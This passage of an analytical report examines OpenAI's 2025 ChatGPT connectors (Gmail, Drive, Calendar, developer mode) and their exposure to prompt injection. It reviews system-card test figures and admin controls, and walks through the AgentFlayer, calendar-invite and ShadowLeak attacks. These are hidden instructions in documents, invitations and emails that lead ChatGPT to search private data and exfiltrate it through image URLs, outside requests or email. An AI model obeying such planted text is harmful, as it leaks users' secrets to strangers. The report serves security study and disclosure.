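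The Business default left the decision to the customers least likely to have a security team. Roetzer had complained in June that the Team plan gave him little way to stop colleagues from connecting confidential sources without oversight. The December page shows that administrators could by then turn off individual connectors for the whole workspace, but they had to know the connectors were on.

Enterprise and Edu administrators could also use role-based access control, which OpenAI had promoted in its September announcement. An administrator defines a role, such as "student" or "finance", decides which features it includes and assigns it to a group of people. A university could, for example, let only its research office use the Gmail connector.

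It is unclear whether role-based control worked for connectors in December. OpenAI wrote on the general page that Enterprise and Edu administrators could use roles to control who had access to connectors. But *RBAC Settings Recommendations for Edu* (2025), a guide dated the same month, states that enabling a connector "applies to everyone in the workspace or no one". The guide names no author but appears to come from OpenAI Academy, the company's training site. It may rely on older information, since OpenAI also described role-based control on the developer mode page.

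The guide is also the only 2025 document for administrators that explicitly judges the risk. It advised universities to switch connectors on, since read-only access did not seem to carry "any significant risk", but to manage access to the underlying services, for example by limiting which groups could connect to the university's Outlook.

Read-only access protects a mailbox from changes, but it already meets two of Willison's three conditions for data theft. The guide's other advice could meet the third, a way for data to leave, because its baseline policy included web search and it recommended deep research for students, staff and faculty. If the guide did come from OpenAI, its assessment fits poorly with the company's July statement that ChatGPT agent's access to connector data brought new risks.

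Administrators could also monitor how people used ChatGPT. OpenAI offers Enterprise and Edu customers a Compliance API, which lets their own software retrieve records of what people do in ChatGPT. In a July 2025 OpenAI Academy page that it later updated, OpenAI advised organisations to plan for ongoing monitoring with these records. In December the records included conversations that used connectors, but OpenAI noted that it had added no fields for developer mode, such as fields for auditing tool calls, the individual requests that ChatGPT sends to a connector.

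If planted text caused ChatGPT to send an odd query to a custom server, a security team investigating the incident could have read the user's question and ChatGPT's answer without finding a separate record of the query. By April 2026 OpenAI was telling administrators that it logged all connector calls in its Compliance Logs platform. It may have started doing so after December, so customers may not have had those logs during the 2025 rollout.

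In the April 2026 copy of the administrators' page, most of what OpenAI wrote about security concerned encryption and access tokens. OpenAI encrypts data in transit and at rest, and stores the tokens with what it calls "strong, audited key-management practices". These measures, like those in the September announcement, hinder intruders and eavesdroppers but do nothing to stop prompt injection, because OpenAI's systems have to decrypt an email before the model can read it. The same copy includes a short passage on prompt injection, but there is no 2025 copy to show whether administrators could read it during the rollout.

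Administrators could also reduce how much outside text the synced Google Drive connector took in. The April 2026 copy describes settings that limit the connector to particular shared drives or folders and exclude some file types. A company could use them to leave out a folder where job applicants or suppliers upload documents. OpenAI presented these settings as part of setup and did not connect them with planted files. In the December copy of the page about synced connectors, OpenAI also said that customers who managed their own encryption keys could not use synced connectors at all.

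### Carnegie Mellon's advice

Carnegie Mellon University's guidance on ChatGPT Edu did name the risk. It told staff and students to avoid activating all connectors by default, to reduce "the risk of prompt injection or data leakage". The page has no date, and the copy is from March 2026. It still uses the word "connectors" and the menu names from OpenAI's 2025 help page, so the university may well have written it before OpenAI renamed connectors in December 2025.

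The university also told people to turn off automatic use of Gmail, Calendar and Contacts. It gave the same steps as OpenAI, but as part of a safety checklist. In another section, it wrote that OpenAI had tested its models against malicious instructions and trained them to resist, but that deep research might still read hidden instructions that mislead the model or expose data.

Some of the advice would reduce the danger directly. If users connect Gmail for only one task and then revoke the permission, ChatGPT cannot read their email the rest of the time. Naming the source in the question makes ChatGPT less likely to open an inbox the user had not thought about.

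Other items on the list are weaker. Clearing the browser history protects against someone who uses the same computer, but has no effect on a planted email. The university told users to stop chatting if they saw unexpected output, which helps only if the attack makes the answer look odd. It also advised against summarising unknown sources without reviewing them first. That is practical for a single document, but for an inbox it means reading all the new messages before asking ChatGPT to summarise them, and few people would connect Gmail if they had to do that.

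## What had OpenAI already published about prompt injection by then?

By 12 August 2025, when Gmail became available in ordinary chat for Pro users, OpenAI had discussed prompt injection in the system cards for Operator, deep research, ChatGPT agent and GPT-5. System cards are the safety reports OpenAI releases with a new model or product. Their contents match Carnegie Mellon's remark that OpenAI had tested its models against malicious instructions and trained them to resist. OpenAI had also warned, in its announcement of ChatGPT agent, that an attacker might obtain data from a connector.

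### Operator and the inbox

In January 2025, OpenAI released Operator, a research preview of a model that used a web browser much as a person does, by looking at the screen, clicking and typing. Concerns about prompt injection had apparently delayed the launch, according to The Decoder, which cited a report by The Information.

OpenAI wrote in its *Operator System Card*, dated 23 January 2025, that Operator might encounter planted instructions in "a malicious website or email".

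In one example in the card, a user asks Operator to check their Gmail, and the inbox contains a request to follow a link and complete a survey. Operator describes the message as coming from the user and asks whether it should go ahead. OpenAI presented this as a successful defence. Operator seems to have accepted that the user wanted the survey done, so it was the request for confirmation that protected the user. OpenAI was already examining how an assistant handles instructions in someone's inbox more than six months before Gmail reached ordinary chat.

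OpenAI tested Operator on 31 prompt injection scenarios that had worked against earlier versions of the model. Without protection, the attacks succeeded in 62% of the scenarios. Adding instructions to the model's prompt reduced that to 47%, and the rate for the final version was 23%, or about seven scenarios. OpenAI reviewed these by hand and judged only one truly concerning. Because the scenarios came from past failures, these percentages don't estimate how often an ordinary user would be affected.

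OpenAI also added a monitor, a separate system that watches the screen and pauses Operator when it suspects an injection. Of 77 attacks by red teamers, people OpenAI had asked to attack the product, the monitor missed one. It raised a false alarm on 46 of 13,704 ordinary screens, about one in 300. After red teamers found new attacks in one session, OpenAI raised the monitor's detection rate from 79% to 99% in a day. Until then, the monitor had been missing about a fifth of the attacks in the test set.

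On sensitive sites such as email services, Operator used "watch mode", which paused its work if the user became inactive or left the page. In January, OpenAI said the reason was that Operator might share sensitive information by mistake. On 23 May, when OpenAI moved Operator to a newer model, o3, it published an addendum that also listed watch mode on email sites as one of its defences against prompt injection (OpenAI, 2025). Twelve days later, OpenAI released the Gmail connector for deep research.

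### Which addresses deep research could open

When OpenAI published the deep research card on 25 February, the feature searched the web and read files that the user uploaded. OpenAI said a planted instruction could make the answer wrong, for example by getting deep research to recommend the wrong product, or could cause exfiltration. In its example of exfiltration, a user asks about some code and includes an API key, a secret string that gives software access to a service. The attacker then gets "the model or the user" to make a network request that contains the key. The exfiltration is server-side if the model makes the request and client-side if the user does.

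OpenAI trained the model on new examples to make it less likely to follow planted instructions. It then added a rule that would help even if the training failed: "we do not allow deep research to navigate to or construct arbitrary URLs". This prevents the model from leaking private data by putting it in a URL it writes.

As written, the rule covers only requests that deep research makes, so it doesn't stop the user from clicking a link in the finished report. OpenAI introduced the rule with "for instance", so it may have had other measures for links. OpenAI also did not define "arbitrary". Deep research has to open some addresses to do its job, and the card doesn't explain how OpenAI decided which ones were acceptable.

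OpenAI's published tests tried five kinds of attack, all meant to change the final answer: making it read "hacked" or "access granted", inserting a random location, advertising a website, or carrying out an irrelevant translation. The tests did not measure leaks. In the text-only tests, with roughly 200 attempts of each kind, between 1.5% and 4% succeeded before the safety training, and one in 985 succeeded afterwards. In a smaller set of tests that also used images, 5% to 19% succeeded before training and one in 181 afterwards.

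These results are somewhat relevant to leaks, since a model that ignores planted text won't follow instructions in it to send out data. But even the untrained model resisted more than 95% of the text attacks, so the test was fairly easy. OpenAI acknowledged that real attacks would probably be more advanced and that some risk remained. It published no figures for how well the address rule worked.

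### No new card when Gmail arrived

In June 2025 OpenAI let deep research read users' email, which put their mailboxes at risk and gave planted text another way in. The company does not appear to have revised the card. A copy from 18 October 2025 still has the February date and does not mention connectors, Gmail or Google Drive. The card's landing page also shows only the February date in a copy from September 2026. OpenAI later put the card on a new website, where the passage on prompt injection is the same in a June 2026 copy. The main difference near that passage is that an unrelated table about severe risks has replaced the list of safeguards, apparently by mistake. The list included the rule on addresses, which still appears in the text.

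OpenAI may have published an assessment of the connectors elsewhere, or kept one private. Its practice with Operator suggests that it published an addendum when it introduced a new model, and the June release gave deep research new sources without announcing a new model. That would explain the missing update, but the public safety assessment still described a product that read the open web and uploaded files. In September, Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Fixed ChatGPT Security Flaw That Put Gmail Data at Risk* (2025) reported that researchers at the security company Radware had found a way to extract Gmail data through deep research.

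### ChatGPT agent and data from a connector

On 17 July, OpenAI publicly assessed the prompt injection risk of connectors when it launched ChatGPT agent, which combined Operator's browser with deep research. In the launch post, OpenAI described how an attacker could hide instructions in invisible parts of a web page and trick the agent into "sharing private data from a connector with the attacker". It told users to weigh the risk and to disable connectors they didn't need for a task. It said that its safeguards significantly reduced the danger but that the agent's overall risk was still higher than Operator's.

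The copy of the post is from September 2026, and OpenAI has since labelled it outdated. The passage still uses the word "connector", which OpenAI dropped in December 2025, so the company probably has not rewritten it.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), in a copy from June 2026, has the same warning about exfiltration "from a Connector". OpenAI expected injections to do more damage than in earlier products because the agent had access to more tools at once. The card is the only one of these documents with results for attempts to steal data. The table shows how often each model resisted these attempts, so higher figures are better.

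| Test | ChatGPT agent | Operator with GPT-4o | Operator with o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore irrelevant instructions or theft attempts on web pages (text browser, artificial examples) | 99.5% | Not given | Not given |
| Ignore irrelevant instructions (visual browser) | 95% | 82% | 89% |
| Avoid leaking data already in the conversation (visual browser) | 78% | 75% | 80% |
| Avoid fetching private data and then leaking it (visual browser) | 67% | 58% | 75% |

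The last row is the closest to an attack on a connected mailbox, because the planted text has to make the agent find the private data before sending it out. The agent failed to resist the attack in a third of those cases, which the 99.5% score alone does not show. It also did worse than the o3 version of Operator on both tests of data theft, although it was better at ignoring irrelevant instructions.

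The 67% doesn't estimate the chance that a real attack would fail, because OpenAI drew the harder scenarios from red teaming and tested the model without the monitors, confirmations and other safeguards around it. OpenAI did not give the number of scenarios, so the gap between 67% and 75% could be partly chance. All three of the harder tests used the visual browser rather than a connector, so OpenAI warned about connector data without publishing a figure for how well the model protected it. The difference between easy and hard tests has lasted. In August 2026, TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reported that direct attacks rarely succeeded against a much newer model, but attacks through tools and outside content succeeded more often.

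### Safeguards that the agent had

OpenAI gave the agent several layers of protection, but some covered email only when the agent accessed it in a certain way. As with Operator, watch mode required the user to supervise while the agent was logged into an email account in its visual browser. The Gmail connector retrieves messages directly from the service without opening that browser, so watch mode, as OpenAI described it, did not require supervision when the agent read the same messages through the connector.

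The difference arose because the connectors could only read, so the agent had to use the browser to send an email. It was also supposed to ask the user first. OpenAI found that it did so in 91% of the relevant cases overall, which the company called an underestimate, and in 99.9% of cases that involved sending high-stakes messages. But an attacker could also steal text by getting the agent to open a web address that contained it, and OpenAI's examples of actions that needed confirmation included only purchases, emails and changes to file permissions.

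OpenAI also switched off ChatGPT's memory in the agent to stop injected instructions from extracting its contents. It restricted the network requests the agent could make from its terminal, the tool for running commands, and limited downloads to images and certain datasets. It left connectors available, even though a mailbox usually contains far more about the user than memory does, probably because many of the tasks it advertised depended on them. Users were responsible for disabling the connectors they did not need.

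Several cybersecurity organisations attacked the agent before its release, concentrating on injections that could steal data. OpenAI withheld the details to avoid helping attackers. This is a normal precaution, but it means outsiders can't tell whether any testers planted an injection in an email that the agent read through a connector.

### Email as the source of the attack

In both July documents, OpenAI's examples put the planted text on a web page and the private data in a connector. The help page *ChatGPT agent* follows the same pattern in a copy from 5 September 2026. In its example, a user asks for a restaurant that suits their calendar and recent emails. While searching, the agent finds a malicious comment that tells it to fetch a password reset code from Gmail and send it to another site. That copy uses the newer word "apps", so OpenAI has edited the page since 2025 and may have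 added the example after the launch.

An inbox connected to ChatGPT can be a source of injected instructions as well as data to protect, which these examples don't make clear. OpenAI had recognised this in January, when it named email as a source of instructions for Operator.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, warned that someone could use a malicious email to make ChatGPT agent disclose data if it had free access to the user's messages, according to heise online's *Sam Altman advises against using your own ChatGPT agent*. The article added that it was unclear whether the agent was that easy to trick. *OpenAI CEO Warns of ChatGPT Agent Data Disclosure Risks* (2025), an entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, lists German articles from 21 July about the warning, three weeks before OpenAI announced Gmail access in chat.

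Altman also called the agent experimental and advised against using it with a lot of personal information, according to *Enterprise pros examine how ChatGPT's agent mode prompts can go awry* (Hurley, 2025). The article, published on 7 August, quotes Bret Kinsella of Telus Digital, a technology services company, on the danger of a command hidden in a calendar entry. Google Calendar became available in ordinary chat five days later.

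Altman's warning shows that OpenAI's leaders understood how an email could attack an assistant that reads the inbox, so ignorance cannot explain why the August release notes omit this kind of attack.

OpenAI released GPT-5, the model that came with automatic use, on 7 August. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), as quoted by CyberScoop, lists prompt injection as one of the priorities for red teaming, alongside violent attack planning, jailbreaks and bioweapons. More than 400 outside testers and experts spent over 9,000 hours on all the campaigns together. So OpenAI was testing GPT-5 against injected instructions while preparing to let the model open Gmail by itself.

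### Different warnings for different readers

How much a person learned about prompt injection depended on which feature they read about. The system cards had the most detail, but mostly researchers, journalists and security staff read them. The deep research card has 35 pages. Most cover subjects such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, and about three discuss prompt injection.

OpenAI gave ordinary users of ChatGPT agent a much shorter version. When IT Brew asked the company in August how to prevent accidental data exposure, it pointed to its help page. Hurley reports that the page advised users to disable connectors unrelated to the task, take over the browser to handle sensitive information, and avoid open-ended requests such as dealing with everything in an inbox. By September 2026 the page also linked to the system card for more on prompt injection, but that copy is too late to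 show whether the link was there at launch.

For connectors in chat and deep research, it is unclear whether OpenAI linked the summer version of its general help page to any of the cards. OpenAI was already cautioning about custom connectors by 7 August, when Hurley quoted it as adding that they were "intended for developer use only".

Developers may have had better information, but OpenAI's blunt warning about developer mode comes from a 2026 copy of its documentation, so it isn't evidence of what programmers building custom connectors read before 12 August 2025.

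Many people belonged to more than one of these audiences. Plus, Pro and Team subscribers were the first to get ChatGPT agent, in July, and they got Gmail in chat in August. OpenAI told them to decide which connectors each agent task needed and disable the rest, but with automatic use, ChatGPT made that decision for them.

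## What did the shared-document and calendar-invite demonstrations show?

Security researchers publicly demonstrated two attacks on connectors in ordinary chat in the weeks around the Gmail launch. On 6 August 2025, six days before Pro users got the Gmail connector, Michael Bargury and Tamir Ishay Sharbat of the security company Zenity showed that a planted document could make ChatGPT take secrets from a connected Google Drive. On 12 September, Eito Miyamura, founder of the security company EdisonWatch, showed that a calendar invitation could make ChatGPT search a user's email and send what it found to a stranger.

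Each attack depended on things the victim had already done, and the calendar attack depended on many. Both teams claimed that the attacker needed only the victim's email address, which is roughly true of what the attacker had to know.

### AgentFlayer and the connected Drive

Bargury and Sharbat gave their talk at Black Hat, a security conference in Las Vegas. Zenity used the name AgentFlayer for a set of attacks on six products, including Google's Gemini and Microsoft 365 Copilot. The fullest account of the ChatGPT attack is *AgentFlayer*, a post by Zenity's research team, Zenity Labs.

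The attacker hides instructions in a document where a human reader won't see them. A victim who has already connected Google Drive to ChatGPT uploads the document and asks for a summary. ChatGPT reads the hidden instructions, searches the Drive for API keys, and puts the keys in the web address of an image in its answer. This is client-side exfiltration because the victim's browser, when it loads the image, sends the keys to a log that the attacker can read.

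OpenAI had anticipated that last step. ChatGPT checks whether an image's address is safe before displaying it, and it rejected the address in the researchers' first attempt, so no image appeared and no keys were sent. The researchers then found a way past the check. Zenity Labs credits another security researcher, Johann Rehberger, with showing earlier that images in ChatGPT's answers could be used to send data out.

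The Decoder's *Agent-based AI systems face growing threats from zero-click and one-click exploits* (2025) reports that Bargury separates "soft" boundaries, such as training a model to resist, from "hard" ones, which make an action technically impossible, and that he has little faith in the soft kind. ChatGPT's check on image addresses was a hard boundary. It stopped the obvious version of the attack but failed because it approved an address that an attacker could misuse, much as an overly broad list of approved sites had failed in Microsoft 365 Copilot.

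The demonstration used OpenAI's own Drive connector in ordinary chat. Zenity Labs did not name the subscription plan. According to OpenAI's release notes, Drive was available in chat on 6 August to Team, Enterprise and Edu workspaces and to Pro users outside Europe, while Plus subscribers had it only in deep research. The group that the speakers' newsletter, *Pwn the Enterprise*, described as affected, "anyone using ChatGPT with the Google Drive connector", was therefore smaller than it sounds, although it included many companies.

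Zenity Labs did not explain whether the victim had selected Drive for that chat. The victim may have had to do so with the ordinary version of the Drive connection, but ChatGPT could search the synced version unprompted, even if the victim was not thinking about Drive.

ChatGPT does not seem to have asked for approval at any point. Zenity Labs wrote that no clicks were necessary after the upload. This fits how OpenAI's own connectors worked, since ChatGPT asked for confirmation only before changing data.

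The researchers extracted only API keys, which are short enough to fit into a web address, as a long contract would not be. Losing a key is still serious, because whoever holds it may be able to use the service it opens. Zenity Labs argued that the same method would work against SharePoint, GitHub or any other connected source. That is plausible, but the post demonstrates it only for Drive.

Zenity also did not publish a success rate. A video of a working attack shows that the attack is possible, but not how often it succeeds. The demonstration probably ran on a model older than GPT-5, which OpenAI released the day after the talk, so it doesn't show how GPT-5 would have responded.

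Two further videos concerned ChatGPT's memory. In one, planted instructions left a false memory that later made ChatGPT recommend a malicious code library to a user who asked for code. In the other, the false memory led ChatGPT to talk the user into a foolish decision. Zenity bases its claim that an attacker could control future conversations as well as the current one on these videos. The attacks presumably require the victim to have Memory switched on.

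### How many clicks is zero?

The publicity made stronger claims than the written account. Zenity's press release (2025) described attacks "without requiring any user action". The talk's abstract, Black Hat's *AI Enterprise Compromise* (2025), promised no phishing, no social engineering and no human in the loop. The Jerusalem Post (2025) reported that the victim did not have to open a file or do anything deliberate.

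But in Zenity Labs' own post, the victim uploads the malicious file, and getting a stranger to do that usually takes some persuasion, or social engineering. The upload version is therefore not zero-click in the sense used here, where the victim handles nothing malicious and only uses the assistant normally. Zenity Labs used the term because the attack requires no further action once the file is in the chat.

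The Decoder described a version that better fits the name, because the victim never chooses the file. The attacker gets the document into the victim's Drive, for instance by sharing it. When the victim later asks ChatGPT for something ordinary, such as a summary of a recent meeting with Sam, ChatGPT retrieves the planted document and sends keys to an outside server. This would also explain the claim about the email address, since a person needs an address to share a Google document with someone.

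Unlike an uploaded file, a planted shared document has to come up when the victim asks a question, so the attacker must guess that there was a meeting with Sam or write something that matches many questions. Colleagues could guess far better than strangers. In discussing uploads, Zenity Labs similarly notes that a malicious insider could plant instructions in every document they can edit.

Zenity's accounts of the entry point differ slightly. Its press release describes an "email-triggered" injection that compromised ChatGPT, while its summary page, *AgentFlayer* (2025), says sessions can be hijacked with "just an email address" and no input from the user. Pro users could not yet use Gmail in ordinary chat, so "email-triggered" probably refers to sharing a document by email address. It could also refer to deep research, which had been able to read Gmail since June, but the step-by-step account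 doesn't involve deep research.

The newsletter's claim that a layperson "has no way to protect themselves" is too strong. People could disconnect Drive when they were not using it, or decline to upload files from strangers while it was connected. OpenAI had given users of ChatGPT agent the first piece of advice in July, but there is no sign that it gave the same advice to people using Drive in ordinary chat.

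### What OpenAI repaired

Zenity reported the attack to OpenAI before the talk. The press release of 6 August lists OpenAI among the companies that had issued patches after responsible disclosure, which means telling a company about a flaw privately before publishing it. Neither the press release nor the newsletter gives the date of the report or of the patch.

According to the newsletter, OpenAI paid a reward of $1,111. Microsoft paid $8,000 for the attack on Copilot Studio, its tool for building assistants. OpenAI at least accepted that its product had a flaw, while Zenity said several other companies called the behaviour intended and declined to make changes.

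It is less clear how much OpenAI repaired. The newsletter lists the status as "fixed (injection we used no longer works)". OpenAI may have only trained or filtered against that particular wording, or it may have tightened the check on image addresses, which would also have stopped other attackers from sending data out that way. Zenity Labs wrote of OpenAI's safeguards that "unfortunately these mitigations aren't enough". OpenAI did not mention the flaw or the repair in the connector entries of its release notes.

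By 6 August, OpenAI had a report of a working theft through one of its connectors, which was more specific than the warnings in its system cards. Six days later it introduced automatic use of connectors, with no warning in the release note.

A careful user of the Drive connector had little reason to expect this. AgentFlayer broke none of the permissions OpenAI had promised to respect, and OpenAI's warning about custom connectors didn't apply to Drive. No known passage in that summer's connector documentation warned that uploading one file could lead ChatGPT to search all the others.

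### An invitation that arrives two days after developer mode

On 10 September OpenAI gave ChatGPT full support for MCP through developer mode. Miyamura posted his video on X two days later.

SecurityWeek's *ChatGPT’s Calendar Integration Can Be Exploited to Steal Emails* describes an attack that starts when the attacker sends the victim a calendar invitation containing instructions for ChatGPT. The victim does not have to accept the invitation. When the victim asks ChatGPT to look at the calendar and help prepare for the day, ChatGPT reads the invitation, searches the inbox for sensitive information and emails it to the attacker.

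SafeBreach, another security company, had already demonstrated a similar attack on Google's Gemini in August, also using calendar invitations. According to SecurityWeek, Miyamura's demonstration was the first aimed at ChatGPT's new calendar integration.

News outlets disagreed about which feature he had attacked. Tom's Hardware's *Compromised Google Calendar invites can hijack ChatGPT’s Gmail connector and leak emails* (2025) presented it as an attack on the Google connectors that OpenAI had released in August, which ChatGPT could use automatically. SecurityWeek reported that the feature was available only in developer mode and that the user had to approve ChatGPT's actions manually.

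SecurityWeek's account is more convincing. Miyamura said the same in a remark quoted in *Google Calendar Invites Can Trigger ChatGPT Data Leaks* (Miliani, 2025), and the products' capabilities also support it. OpenAI's Gmail connector could read messages but not send them, and InfoQ (2025) noted that ChatGPT's built-in tools had been limited mainly to reading before developer mode. ChatGPT needed something else to email the stolen text, and a custom connector was the obvious candidate. OpenAI's own connectors may have done the reading and a custom one the sending, but Miyamura framed the whole demonstration around the new MCP support.

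### What the victim had to set up

This means many more conditions had to be met than having an email address. Developer mode was open to Plus and Pro subscribers on the web, as The Decoder and VentureBeat reported at launch. TechBriefly's guide of 22 September said Plus users could not add custom connectors, perhaps because it followed a help page that OpenAI had not yet updated.

A subscriber had to turn on developer mode in the advanced connector settings, then connect a server that could send email. Edison Watch's *OpenEdison*, the instructions for the company's own open-source security tool, says that to use the tool with ChatGPT, a person creates a connector, enters the server's address, ticks a box marked "I trust this application" and selects developer mode again in every new chat. Miyamura's demonstration may not have used this tool, but any custom connector went through the same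 settings.

The victim also had to approve the email. VentureBeat reported that users could expand the confirmation request to see exactly what ChatGPT was about to send. Anyone who did so could have seen an unfamiliar recipient and their own private messages in the text.

Miyamura disclosed this condition but argued that it would not hold up in practice, because "decision fatigue is a real thing" and people would simply click approve each time. OpenAI's rules for these prompts strengthen his argument. ChatGPT treats every tool as one that changes data unless the server labels it read-only, according to OpenAI's page on developer mode (copy of 24 September 2026), and VentureBeat described the same rule at launch. With an unlabelled server, ChatGPT would therefore ask before reading the calendar and before searching the inbox, so the user would have approved two harmless-looking requests before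 the dangerous request to send the email appeared.

Users could also tell ChatGPT to remember an approval for the rest of a conversation. Someone who did this when sending a real email might not have had a chance to stop the next one. Miyamura published no figures on how many people would notice, and a proper test of the confirmation step would need users who did not know an attack was coming.

The calendar-invite attack also depended on Google Calendar's settings. Tom's Hardware advised readers to let only invitations from known senders, or those they had accepted, appear on the calendar automatically. With that setting, ChatGPT would not find a stranger's invitation on the calendar unless the victim had accepted it.

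The table sets out what each version required.

| | Uploaded document | Shared document | Calendar invitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the attacker does | Gets the victim to upload a file | Shares a file that matches a later question | Sends an invitation that reaches the calendar |
| Connector | OpenAI's Google Drive connector | OpenAI's Google Drive connector | Custom connector, at least for sending email |
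| Plans at the time | Pro (outside Europe), Team, Enterprise, Edu | Pro (outside Europe), Team, Enterprise, Edu | Plus and Pro, with developer mode on |
| What the victim asks | A summary of the file | An ordinary question, such as one about a meeting | Help preparing for the day |
| Confirmation | None reported | None reported | Yes, before ChatGPT sends the email |
| How the data leaves | Image that the browser loads | Request to an outside server | Email to the attacker |
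| Success rate | Not published | Not published | Not published |

### No report, no reply

EdisonWatch did not report its findings to OpenAI. SecurityWeek explained that the weakness belongs to a known class and affects other companies' assistants too, and that AI companies are generally aware of it. That is a fair description of prompt injection, but the decision left OpenAI with no specific report to act on. SecurityWeek, Tom's Hardware and Miliani quote no response from the company.

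OpenAI later limited custom connectors to reading for Pro users, according to the December 2025 copy of its help article on developer mode. This limit would have prevented ChatGPT from sending the email. Nothing connects it to Miyamura's video, and OpenAI may have had other reasons for it. By September 2026, the developer page again listed Pro for both reading and writing, along with Plus and the plans for organisations.

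Zenity's press release promotes its security platform for AI agents, and EdisonWatch released the first version of its open-source tool around the time of the video. These commercial interests help explain why the headline claims emphasised the email address and mentioned the settings only in the details. They don't make the attacks less real, and OpenAI's payment to Zenity independently confirms one of them.

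### A warning that fitted one attack

Users of developer mode had much clearer documentation than users of the Drive connector. VentureBeat had already quoted the "powerful but dangerous" warning the day after launch, so OpenAI did not add it in reaction to the video.

A developer who read OpenAI's warning would have expected roughly the kind of attack Miyamura showed, but OpenAI did not explain that the injection could come from a stranger's calendar invitation through a legitimate server. The advice to "watch for prompt injections" is also hard to follow when the text is in an event the user has never opened. In practice, the user could watch only the confirmation requests.

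When developer mode launched, Willison wrote on Hacker News that it came with "plenty of warnings" but doubted that people would take much notice of them. He expected most people experimenting with MCP not to understand how prompt injection worked.

Outside developer mode, OpenAI's own connectors supplied most of what Miyamura's attack needed. With automatic use on, ChatGPT could read a stranger's invitation and search Gmail without asking for approval. It lacked a way to send the results out, but the August attack on Drive had used one, an image that the browser loaded automatically. Neither team demonstrated the two methods combined, and OpenAI's fix may have blocked the image route by September. Data could also leave from OpenAI's own servers, as The Record reported of an attack that Radware had disclosed to OpenAI in June.

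## What did the malicious-email demonstrations show?

Radware, a network and application security company, published that attack on 18 September 2025 and called it ShadowLeak. Its researchers planted one email in a Gmail account connected to deep research. When the user asked for research on the day's emails, deep research took an employee's name and address from another message and sent them to an outside server. In January 2026 Radware published ZombieAgent, a set of attacks on ChatGPT's connectors and memory that worked after OpenAI had repaired the first flaw.

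### What ShadowLeak needed

Gabi Nakibly, Zvika Babo and Maor Uziel describe the conditions for the attack in Radware's *ShadowLeak*. The user had connected Gmail and let deep research use both the mailbox and the web. The mailbox contained the attacker's email and a genuine message with information worth stealing. The user then asked a question that led deep research to read both messages. In the demonstration, the user asked for research on that day's emails and on every source that might explain the process for new employees.

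ShadowLeak required far less of the victim than Miyamura's calendar attack. It needed no developer mode, custom connector or approval, and the victim did not have to open the email or upload a file, so it was zero-click in the strict sense, unlike the upload version of Zenity's attack. The main limit on exposure was that users had to select Gmail each time they started a deep research request.

Deep research retrieved both the genuine message and the attacker's email through the Gmail connector, then followed the instructions in the attacker's email. An attacker can hide such instructions from human readers with white text or a tiny font. Deep research copied the name and address from the genuine message into a URL and opened it with its browsing tool, which sent the data to the attacker's server.

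Radware reported that deep research did this without asking for confirmation or displaying anything in the interface. The claim that it displayed nothing may be too strong. Embrace The Red had pointed out that a side panel showed which tools deep research was calling, and Radware's researchers could read parts of the model's reasoning while it worked. A user who watched closely might have noticed something, but deep research could take half an hour, and few people would watch it for that long.

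### Early failures and a 100% success rate

The researchers' first emails failed. Deep research recognised a direct request to send personal data to an outside address as malicious and also refused several disguised versions. It treated the researchers' address as suspicious and searched for it online instead of opening it. Later emails worked some of the time, but in some runs deep research opened the address and left out the data. Infosecurity Magazine's *Zero-Click Vulnerability in ChatGPT's Agent Enables Silent Gmail Data Theft* described a long phase of trial and error before the attack worked.

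These failures are evidence that OpenAI's safety training had some effect. But resisting most attempts is less useful when an attacker can repeat this trial and error on their own account and send the victim only the version that works.

Radware wrote that the final version achieved "a 100% success rate in repeated tests" but did not publish the number of tests, so the figure means little. If Radware ran five tests, an attack that works 80% of the time would have about a one in three chance of succeeding in all of them. Radware did not report results for other questions or mailboxes. The one question it published suited the attack, since a request for every relevant source may make a visit to an outside page look like part of the task.

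OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) gives a lower success rate, 50%, for an attack email with the same wording. OpenAI didn't publish the number of tests either. Radware said the email it published was one of several variants that worked, so the two figures may describe different versions. Even at 50%, a single email would be enough to steal data from half of the recipients who asked ChatGPT a suitable question.

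### The rule on web addresses

OpenAI said in its February system card for deep research that it did not let the model open or construct arbitrary web addresses. Radware's ShadowLeak demonstration is hard to reconcile with that claim, because the model built an address containing private data and opened it on an untrusted server.

Radware's account of the restrictions is somewhat inconsistent. The researchers thought that some of their requests had failed because of extra checks on suspicious addresses, but they also wrote that they saw no restriction comparable to the one limiting where images in ChatGPT's answers can come from. Some check probably existed but worked unreliably, since Radware noticed that the same request could fail once and succeed the next time.

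The rule predated the connectors. It may have covered addresses on web pages but not those in a user's email, or OpenAI may have applied it less strictly than the sentence suggests. OpenAI has not said which is the case.

### Why an organisation could not see the leak

Companies usually watch for data theft on equipment they control. A secure web gateway inspects the requests that employees' computers send to websites, endpoint software monitors the computers, and browser policies can block particular sites. ShadowLeak bypassed all of these because it sent the data from OpenAI's servers, while the employee's computer communicated only with ChatGPT, which the company had approved.

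The Record's *OpenAI fixes zero-click ShadowLeak vulnerability affecting ChatGPT Deep Research agent* quotes Nakibly and Babo as saying such attacks are "nearly impossible to detect from the perspective of the ChatGPT business customer". They said the traffic looked from outside like sanctioned use of the assistant.

Some evidence would remain outside the company's network logs. The attacker's email stays in the mailbox unless somebody deletes it, and Enterprise and Edu customers could retrieve records of conversations that used connectors. An investigator who already suspected a leak might therefore find the email, but nothing in the network logs would raise that suspicion.

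Radware suggested two defences. Organisations could clean emails before an assistant reads them, for example by removing invisible text, though Radware expected this to help only a little. For Gmail, the cleaning would have to happen before the message reached the mailbox, because the connector reads messages directly from Google. The second defence, which Radware preferred, was to monitor the agent continuously and block any action that did not fit what the user had asked for.

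Radware has a commercial interest in the second suggestion, since it invited readers in the same post to join a private beta of its own protection for AI agents. It also didn't explain how customers could monitor an agent that runs on OpenAI's servers, though its main point was that they can't see what happens there. In summer 2025, OpenAI was in a much better position to do that. Customers could more easily remove one of the conditions, by leaving Gmail disconnected or keeping it out of research that used the web.

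### Gmail and the other connectors

Radware demonstrated ShadowLeak only on Gmail. It argued that the same pattern would work with any deep research connector, including Google Drive, Google Calendar, Outlook, SharePoint, Dropbox, Box, Teams, GitHub, HubSpot, Notion and Linear. An attacker might plant instructions in a file, an invitation, a chat message or a customer record.

Other experiments support part of this inference. Zenity had shown that ChatGPT would follow instructions in a document and search Google Drive, and Miyamura had shown that it would follow instructions in an invitation and search the calendar. Neither experiment used deep research, but deep research could send data out in the same way regardless of which connector had supplied it.

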